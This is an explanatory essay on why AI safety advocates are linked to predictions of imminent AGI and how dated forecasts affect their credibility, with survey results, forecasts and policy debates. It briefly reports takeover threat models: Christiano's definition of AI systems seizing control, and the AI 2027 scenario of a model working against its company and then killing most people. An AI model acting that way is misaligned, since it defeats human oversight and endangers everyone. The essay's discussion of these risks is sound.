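# How AI safety advocates came to be identified with predictions of imminent AGI, and what it does to their credibility

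## AI safety, AGI and the dates attached to them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. Much of it is technical research. AI safety advocates argue publicly for that research, or for rules or restraints on the companies that build AI. Many advocates worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They commonly expect that danger to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

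Advocates often find that listeners have already filled in a date for them. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab, complained about this to the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose interviews with people in the field ran in MIT Technology Review in December 2025. When Krueger talks about AI safety, people assume that he expects dangerous AI very soon. They also assume that he expects it to come from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In his view the case for worrying needs neither assumption. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and his own notice of the article, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, records that others shared the grievance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told him the case "isn't about imminence." (The "doomers" of the title is a mostly hostile label for people who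 warn of existential risk from AI. Few of them choose it.)

Krueger does expect dangerous AI fairly soon, but he objects to people treating the date as a premise of his argument. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes its course. On the podcast For Humanity, he said humanity had less than five years to make that change. A near date is a forecast that puts AGI, or disaster from it, within about five years of the statement, so people who assume Krueger has one in mind are about right.

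The objection matters for his credibility, meaning how competent and honest an audience thinks he is. Listeners who think a warning depends on a date have a reason to dismiss the warning when that date passes, even if the speaker never gave a date.

### Four claims that travel together

A warning about advanced AI can contain up to four claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI could be catastrophic.
3. AGI is near.
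4. Current methods, which mostly means larger and better-trained language models, will produce it.

The argument for AI safety can rest on two claims, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) is possible and that it is dangerous. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. That claim is conditional and would be just as true or false if nobody built superintelligence until 2090.

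Timing is harder to leave out once someone asks why the work is urgent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a self-described "ultra-minimal" argument that superintelligence is a matter of time and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person, it argues, should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and humanity might not long survive it. A listener can accept this without believing a forecast, only admitting that the near future is not safe. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, used an even looser timeframe, telling Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it.

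Some people hold that AGI is possible and dangerous but reject both of the other claims. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in roughly the next 10 to 15 years. Its author thinks, "though not super strongly," that humanity does not yet have the ideas it would need. The essay predates the results of 2026 and the estimate may have changed since, but its author was working out how to reduce existential risk while thinking AGI was probably far off. The author also disliked giving probabilities, partly because people copy them from one another and partly because a single number hides the reasoning behind it.

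Unlike most of his colleagues, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he wrote that he expects it to come from a very different kind of AI, "brain-like AGI." He still put the probability of doom high in the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, also separates AGI from the current technology. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called AGI possible and said that nobody can really align language models, meaning get them to reliably do what people intend.

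Doubting that language models will lead to AGI does not settle when AGI will arrive either. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that new methods used to take years to pay off, and that most of those years went into building up computing power. Companies now have that computing power, so if somebody invents a better method in 2030, a leading lab could quickly use it to train models the size of a human brain.

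People outside AI safety also predict that AGI is near. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects some of these predictions from executives in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come before the end of Donald Trump's term, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta claimed that superintelligence was "in sight." Accelerationists, who favour fast development with few restrictions, often expect AGI soon too.

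The four claims are logically separate, but it isn't unreasonable to guess that a typical advocate believes all of them. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is one dissenter's estimate of the people he disagrees with, so the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on. If he is even roughly right, a listener who assumes that an unfamiliar advocate is thinking of language models will usually be correct. Krueger's complaint still holds, because many advocates can share a belief without their argument depending on it.

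### What the 2026 forecasts put a date on

In AI safety, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A good one gives probabilities across a range of years. Alexander published his in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, after a dispute with someone who had misread his views. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the scenario he considers most likely, it arrives in 2031. A careless reader could mistake any of these four years for his prediction. He had also worked on AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. Some readers assumed its dates were his, though he had said at the time that he gave only about a 20% chance to progress that fast.

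Forecasters also date different events, so comparing their dates can mislead. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists half a dozen things that people may mean by the time remaining, from the first AI system with a particular ability, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Three of the most prominent estimates of 2026 show how much this matters.

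The nearest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could only have one or the other. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the work. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier,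 even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

Paul Christiano put a date on the risk of an AI takeover. He runs the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, told an audience in Toronto on November 9 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He gave no firm number and said any number would be a subjective opinion. He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he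 hoped the real odds were much lower.

This date is for a risk, which is easily mistaken for a prediction. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano in September put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He had grown more alarmed by November, so those figures may be out of date. Someone who gives a disaster a 15% chance within three years thinks it probably won't happen in that time, but would still be right to call the risk high.

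The latest of the three dates comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others from April 20 to May 11. Its definition of AGI was demanding. The system had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047.

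People tend to quote the 2050 date without the condition attached to it. Multiplying the panel's medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts even odds later than 2050. This is a rough estimate, since the medians need not come from the same person.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from definitions, because an AI that replaces AI researchers would not necessarily replace accountants, and partly from timing, because the panel answered months before METR's report. A large disagreement remains. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found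 that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. That is a reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, though no one knows how far the error carries over to a forecast about 2050.

The choice of milestone also affects what the public hears. In one large survey, AI researchers estimated when machines could do every task and, separately, every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that the answers about tasks got far more coverage.

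Individual forecasts also move, both earlier and later. In December 2025 the group's new model (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved up from about 2030 to 2027. A year-old date from any of these forecasters probably no longer reflects their view.

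### How the dates became prominent

Predictions with dates go back at least to 1993, when the writer Vernor Vinge said that superhuman machine intelligence would be possible within thirty years. But several of the best-known warnings had no date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. That year the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark warned with Stuart Russell that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all," as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Two open letters followed in 2023. One asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, and the other, a single sentence, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had a year in its title. OpenAI's GPT-5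 came out that August and disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* places that story on the same day as OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Who has to decide whom to believe

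Most people who hear these warnings cannot check them. Some of the best evidence is held inside the companies. According to Infobae, Christiano complained in Toronto that outsiders cannot see the private data three METR researchers spent weeks going through at Anthropic. The public evidence takes expertise to read, and even the AI Futures Project could not say with confidence why its own model had been so far off. Listeners therefore rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials, employer, tone, or the outcome of their last prediction.

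Journalists on deadline have to say in a clause what a person believes, and a signature on a public statement is a handy cue. In late 2025 Gizmodo introduced the signers of a call to prohibit superintelligence, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as experts who "do believe superintelligence is imminent." The call was for a ban until certain conditions are met, and a person who expects superintelligence in 2060 could sign it. The reporter may have known the signers' views from elsewhere, but could not have inferred them from the signatures alone.

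Officials must decide whether to spend money and political capital now on a harm that may never come, while many other people ask them to do the same for other harms. Few have time to work through a forecasting model, so it is natural for them to ask who is making the request, who pays that person, and whether earlier warnings proved correct.

Members of the public mostly hear the warnings second-hand, and have little to judge them by except how the people giving them behave. Alex Wennerberg, a blogger outside the field, judges them this way in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). He declines to evaluate whether the predictions are true. He presumes that AI safety researchers think superintelligence is imminent and accepts that they are sincere, but finds that their conduct doesn't fit that belief. If he believed in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year,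 he writes, he would be out of his mind with fear, yet these people publish charts. One researcher gave a 20% chance of disaster within a year, with dry qualifiers. Another's estimate of more than 10% within the decade sounded to him like a fun fact. The measured tone probably helps these researchers with colleagues who read forecasts for a living, but it makes Wennerberg wonder why they have so much trouble convincing people that they mean it.

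## The case for keeping arrival dates out of the safety argument

Stuart Russell denies that the safety case rests on imminence, and in the MIT Technology Review interviews he explained why by comparing AI to a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would wait until 2066 to think about it. People would ask how long it takes to build something that can deflect it, and start early enough to finish. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, which is a reason to start sooner.

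The asteroid argument is about lead time. Suppose AGI is 25 years away, and governments would need 20 years to negotiate international rules and get them working. Then they have to start within five years. The latest safe starting date is the arrival date minus the lead time, so governments may need to start soon even if AGI is decades away.

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the calculation needs probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the odds of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the rules take 20 years and work starts at the end of 2026, they will be ready at the end of 2046. A straight line between the panel's two figures gives roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives before then. Starting five years later raises that chance to about 41%. Someone who accepts the panel's odds, and so thinks AGI probably won't arrive by 2050, can still want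 to start now.

Advocates used to argue this way routinely. In the first post of her new Substack, Helen Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" were those who saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They said that work should begin right away because safety research, international agreement and better security at AI companies could take years or decades. Even a real chance within 20 years was a bold claim then, and one 2016 essay took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

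The lead-time argument still depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI were 200 years off, a 20-year lead time would give nobody a reason to start this decade. The argument holds only if there is a decent chance that AGI arrives within the lead time plus a few years. That claim is much easier to defend than a forecast of AGI in 2027, and it could still be true if 2027 passed without AGI.

Another of Russell's arguments barely depends on when AGI arrives. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his comparison with European nuclear plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. Some AI companies, he said, publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10–20%. The nuclear figure is a yearly rate and the extinction figure is a total, but a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is still one in 1,000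 per year, ten thousand times the nuclear limit. (Russell's own multiple, 10 to 50 million, is more than his figures support.) The argument does depend on the 10%, which is a guess, and a listener who finds it absurd has no reason to consider the comparison.

### Who pays for a missed date

Toner's objection to near dates is about reputation. In the same MIT Technology Review interviews, she worried that if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, people will say that everyone who predicted it made a fool of themselves and should never be listened to again. She thought this would be unfair to forecasters who had given 2027 only a modest probability or had since changed their minds. She also feared it would hurt the reputations of people who worry about AI safety but never gave a near date.

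The predicted dates may prove right. Toner was speaking in 2025, when many forecasts were moving later, but the AI Futures Project's newest forecast is for 2027. Her point is about who would be harmed if the dates prove wrong.

Suppose a hundred advocates talk to the same officials, and one of them predicts a date for AGI that turns out to be wrong. All of them lose some trust, so most of the harm falls on the ninety-nine who got none of the attention the prediction brought. Economists call this an externality, which usually leads people to do too much of the harmful thing, here predicting dates. An individual advocate also gains little by holding back. David Krueger's listeners assume a date whether he mentions one or not, so an advocate who gives no date can still be blamed for somebody else's forecast. Even if all hundred would be better off with fewer predicted dates, no single advocate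 has much reason to be the first to stop.

Near dates also spread better than distant ones. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, asks people to re-evaluate if the situation still seems dire in the same way when 2028 comes. A commenter objected that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037. The post's author hadn't known that, and had heard almost entirely about AGI in the next few years.

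Others in the discussion attributed this to publicity. *AI 2027* had its own website, with animations, and someone made a YouTube video about it, while most forecasts of 2035 get less attention. One commenter defended the emphasis on short timelines because a world in which AGI comes soon is the one that needs action now. The same commenter still expected a lot of people to conclude that advocates had confidently predicted short timelines, with "unfortunate social accounting" to follow. This can happen without anyone exaggerating. One of the *AI 2027* writers was asked under *Consider chilling out in 2028* whether the scenario's date was meant to scare people, and replied that they had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

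### A warning from 2023

People in the field had this worry well before *AI 2027* came out. In June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who work on AI risk, suggested that the publicity might have succeeded too soon. Its author's rough guess was that AI capable of threatening humanity was 15 to 40 years away, but colleagues outside the field seemed to be taking the news coverage as a warning about the next few years.

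The post imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought large benefits and some ordinary harms but nothing close to a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks silly, and the politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. But the dangerous period is only just beginning, so advocates have lost their support when they need it most. To avoid this, the author wanted advocates to tell the public that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come and that it is quite likely more than a decade away. Work should start anyway, because dangerous AI could come sooner and the work is slow.

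The most persuasive reply was that people would be able to see the progress. If transformative AI took another 20 or 30 years, AI in 2033 would still be impressive, with bigger advances obviously on the way, so few people would think the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. The author called this plausible to likely and a strong counter-argument. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the public would see a useful and apparently harmless technology and conclude that "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful.

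Both sides can find support in what happened next. GPT-5 achieved state-of-the-art benchmark scores, as Obsolete notes, but disappointment with it still helped put advocates on the defensive. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, describes a technology that kept getting a bit more useful every month while opinion swung around it. Predictions of near arrival became popular after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, lost favour during 2025, and regained it in early 2026. A safety case tied to those predictions would have gained and lost support with them, though nothing about the danger had changed.

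The advocates did recover, because AI progressed. Donald Trump effectively ended safety-testing requirements at the start of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of mind to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. This supports the optimistic reply, but the recovery came less than a year after GPT-5. The people arguing in 2023 were worried about a wait of decades, which advocates have not yet faced.

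### Whether good policy depends on the date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in building the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that most new forecasts don't matter to anyone with a sound policy. In her view, a pause makes sense across a wide range of dates, and a plan that has to change every time a forecast moves is too fragile. She had seen people give up projects that might produce results in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse ones. She also thought forecasts were a bad way to persuade outsiders, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger.

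Her post drew a lot of agreement. David Manheim replied that if a country needs a policy for 90% unemployment or a risk of extinction, it needs the same policy whether it has five years or seven.

A commenter called tlevin also raised good objections. He pointed out that the date determines whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions, which affects whom advocates should try to persuade. It also affects whether the people making those decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025, and so how valuable a public warning is compared with research. He added that careful forecasts had already drawn people in governments to AGI who would otherwise have been working on other problems.

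Another commenter cited Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most, while AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore thought trying to time a pause was overly clever, because people need time to get used to the idea and she expected a campaign to gain influence by exercising it.

I̶t̶ seems to matter a great deal how large the disagreement about dates is.

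Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought that whether AGI is 2, 5 or 20 years away affects decisions, but that the evidence is too weak to support much finer distinctions. This is more convincing than Elmore's position. The further away AGI is, the longer a pause would make people go without the benefits of better AI, so somebody who expects AGI in 2060 could reasonably reject a pause that would be sensible if AGI were coming in 2028. Elmore's own argument also depends on rough timing, because her post begins from the premise that the risk is "too high and too close."

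### The charge that near dates sped up AI

Gary Marcus thinks predictions of imminent AGI sped up AI development, which he considers worse than the damage to advocates' credibility. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), he argued that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity by announcing that language models would soon change the world. The publicity was especially useful because these people seemed independent of the industry. In his account, investors made the companies rich on a promise of AGI, and the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus also feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI does arrive. He wants much more work on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time.

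He was building on an essay by Casey Mock, who teaches applied ethics and technology policy at Duke and used to lobby for Amazon. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reprints long extracts from it. Mock was writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Mock compared Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to a six-year-old who rides past a McDonald's after watching its commercials all day. For years the safety community had insisted that whoever controls AI controls the future. It planned for officials who would respond sensibly to a careful argument, and never considered what an impulsive official would do after hearing that claim.

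Landau-Taylor (2025) had already made the general accusation in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, writing that these activists had only accelerated AI in the past and were on track to do it again.

Mock's argument would work almost as well without dates. An official who hears that AI will determine who controls the future has a reason to want it, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2045. Removing the year might make him less hurried, but he would lose interest only if advocates stopped calling AI powerful, and its power is why they are worried.

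Investors care more about the year, so that half of the charge is a better argument for leaving dates out. A commenter on Elmore's post called titotal predicted that an investor who believed in short timelines but didn't care about the risk would rush to put money into AI. Ben West had feared the same before publishing a paper he thought Elmore might have had in mind, but said it hadn't happened. The venture capitalists he dealt with mostly wanted to fund small startups built on existing models, since few had enough money to invest in the big labs. He noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. West admitted that the people who contacted him were not a fair sample, and we can't infer the effect of years of warnings from one paper. But Marcus doesn't measure the effect at all. Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were also telling investors that AGI or superintelligence was close, and investors probably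 didn't wait for the two men's critics to agree before putting money in.

### Urgency and honesty without a date

Advocates who leave out the date could lose the attention they need, because a danger that might arrive at any time in the next 30 years has to compete with problems that are already here. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," according to Fortune (2026). But Coxon had also just quit his job over the risk, and Anthropic researchers publicly backed his account, so this one case can't show how much the date contributed to the reaction.

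By contrast, Russell made a careful case without a date in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report on the same affair. A senator would probably not have called it scary as hell. Russell described how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but he gave no year and stressed that current systems pose no such threat. Over the next year or two, he was more worried about people misusing AI.

Undated warnings can get attention too. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which gave no date. A frightening product may have more effect than any statement. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of its hacking abilities, though the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House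 had begun talking to the big labs about regulating AI somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, which Russell said would have been unthinkable six months earlier. He also passed on an unnamed chief executive's view that governments won't step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

This is awkward for the lead-time argument, which is meant to get people to start before the danger is visible. If governments act only once they can see what a model does, the undated case may be sound and still fail to get the 20-year project started on time.

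An advocate can argue from only some of their beliefs without deceiving anyone. Scott Alexander has published his timeline in detail, where anyone can look it up, but his argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* doesn't depend on it. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence.

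Omitting the date is harder to defend when knowing it would change what the listener does. An advocate who expects AGI in 2028 might tell a senator only that it could come within 30 years. The senator might then reasonably back a treaty that will take 20 years, which the advocate would expect to arrive 18 years late, even though everything the advocate said was true. The message proposed on the forum in 2023 has a similar flaw. Its author could honestly tell the public that dangerous AI was quite likely more than a decade away, but Eli Lifland, whose median for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027, could hardly do so now.

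A range avoids some of this. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within the next year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That forecast doesn't depend on a single year, and the senator could still learn from it that a 20-year treaty is probably too slow. A hurried reporter could still quote only "the next year or two".

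Refusing to answer is probably worse. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, and that people who seem ashamed of their concerns teach others to treat those concerns as shameful. "When?" is a natural question to ask someone who has just said that AI could kill everyone, and an advocate who dodges it is likely to give the same impression of shame.

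## The case for publishing the dates advocates believe

Daniel Kokotajlo has given a more detailed forecast of when AGI will arrive than almost anyone. He worked on OpenAI's governance team and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then set up the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. He thinks people who expect AGI soon should publish their dates, with enough detail for events to prove them wrong.

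### What *AI 2027* predicted

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, its AI systems have sped up its algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals one of its models in early 2027. Over that year, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that the newest model is working against the company. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to continue, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In one ending they continue, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other they slow down, and people stay in control.

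Despite the title *AI 2027*, the authors thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. The opening of the web page calls the scenario their "best guess". A footnote to those words explains that the story shows something like their mode, the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, was somewhat later. At publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

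A supplement on the same website showed how unsure they were. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2026 to some time after 2050.

*AI 2027* uses that year partly for convenience. It was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and by the time he changed his mind, moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of work. A detailed story also tends to move faster than real events would, even when its author is careful. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland imagined a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out, though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over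 two years. Such a writer also leaves out delays because each one is unlikely, even though several will probably happen.

### Forecasts that can fail

*AI 2027* complains that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. It argues that "sticking our necks out" with concrete predictions, and getting others to state their disagreements publicly, would make it possible to check years later who was right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. If a critic calls 2027 absurd without giving another date, and AGI arrives in 2031, nobody will be able to tell whether the critic or Kokotajlo was closer. Kokotajlo published the scenario expecting people to call him discredited in 2028.

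Kokotajlo's own career is some evidence that publishing dates can build trust. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". It anticipated chatbots that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him about a year later. Astral Codex Ten also lists what he got wrong, including a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was not a neutral judge, since he was promoting the sequel. People who published bad scenarios in 2021 also mostly don't get asked to write another, so there is a selection effect. Still, nobody could have checked Kokotajlo's judgement if he had written only that AI might become very powerful some day.

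Publishing the details also let outsiders find mistakes. Lifland told AXRP that two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had pointed out problems in the timelines model, and that his group changed the model as a result. He found the rival scenarios less exciting than he had hoped.

### Telling people what you expect

The argument from honesty doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate. People who hear only that AI deserves attention may plan for decades that the researchers don't expect them to have, as a senator might by backing a 20-year treaty. The researchers can deceive people this way without lying, just as a doctor who expects a patient to die within two years would deceive the patient by saying only that nobody lives forever.

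Scientists normally keep quiet until they have strong evidence. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, thinks this is the wrong norm when the stakes are so high, because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists now. He makes this argument in the discussion under *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026).

Advocates can also lose credibility by withholding the dates they believe. A missed date makes an advocate look incompetent, but being caught giving colleagues one forecast and voters a milder one makes them look dishonest. A reputation for dishonesty is probably harder to repair. Listeners can add two years to every date from a forecaster who is always too early, but they can't correct for someone who says things they don't believe. Jacob Coxon has already accused AI executives of softening their words in public.

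An honest forecaster can't always tell which belief to publish. Lifland's two models gave him medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030 because he thought the models might be wrong. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in less than five years. His median would be somewhat later if he took other people's opinions into account, but he said he usually states something close to his own view before deferring to others, since otherwise everyone ends up deferring to everyone else. Either number is honest if he explains which one it is. Many advocates have no worked-out forecast and should say so.

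### Policies that are a mistake if there is plenty of time

Holly Elmore argued that a sound policy works across a wide range of dates. *What if the timelines are correct?*, a March 2025 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that this is true of policies that require little sacrifice and much less true of those that require a lot. Clark said he wanted to be more forthright about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during the current presidential term. Before the essay, he had advocated only "no regret" measures, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. These included outside testing organisations, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, and investment in chips, electricity and security at AI companies.

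Clark then asked whether these would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". The more extreme measures are ones he expected people to regret if AI turned out to be further away:

- Companies could adopt security strict enough to stop spies and disloyal employees, at the cost of making work there miserable and slowing everything down.
- Governments could require outside testing before a company releases a model, which adds friction and could provoke a backlash.
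- Advocates could talk loudly about particular ways to misuse AI, and perhaps demonstrate them, to get policymakers' attention.

An official choosing among such measures needs to know roughly how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Suppose a security rule prevents losses worth ten times its cost if AGI arrives within three years, and does no good otherwise. The rule is worth having only if the chance of AGI within three years is above 10%.

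People can agree on many policies without agreeing on that chance, as a debate in Washington in May 2025 shows. Lifland debated Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish reports that both wanted companies to be more open about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses. But Kapoor expected people to keep a lasting role in checking AI's work, while Lifland thought AI would soon take over that role.

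Talking loudly about misuse is the measure that puts advocates' credibility at risk. Somebody who believes the danger is close has a good reason to dramatise it, because a quieter warning may not get through in time. But if the danger doesn't appear, Clark wrote, they could look like Chicken Little and will have "desensitized people to future risks". They might also inspire somebody to try the misuse they described. Leaving out the year wouldn't help much, since calling a threat imminent is enough to look foolish later. Clark had no solution beyond discussing the trade-offs openly. Acting on near dates does carry these risks, but staying silent wouldn't solve his problem, because the quiet measures fail under his own forecast.

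### The title and the footnote

The most serious objection to *AI 2027* is that people remember the title and never see the uncertainty. There is plenty of evidence of this. The New York Times ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". dkalish, who had followed Lifland's debate closely and was fairly sympathetic, still wrote that Lifland and his colleagues predicted superintelligent AI "in two years".

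Scholars made the mistake too. According to the abstract of *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), *AI 2027* and another 2025 work assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. Yet Lifland had given at least a 10% chance that even a superhuman coder would arrive only after 2050.

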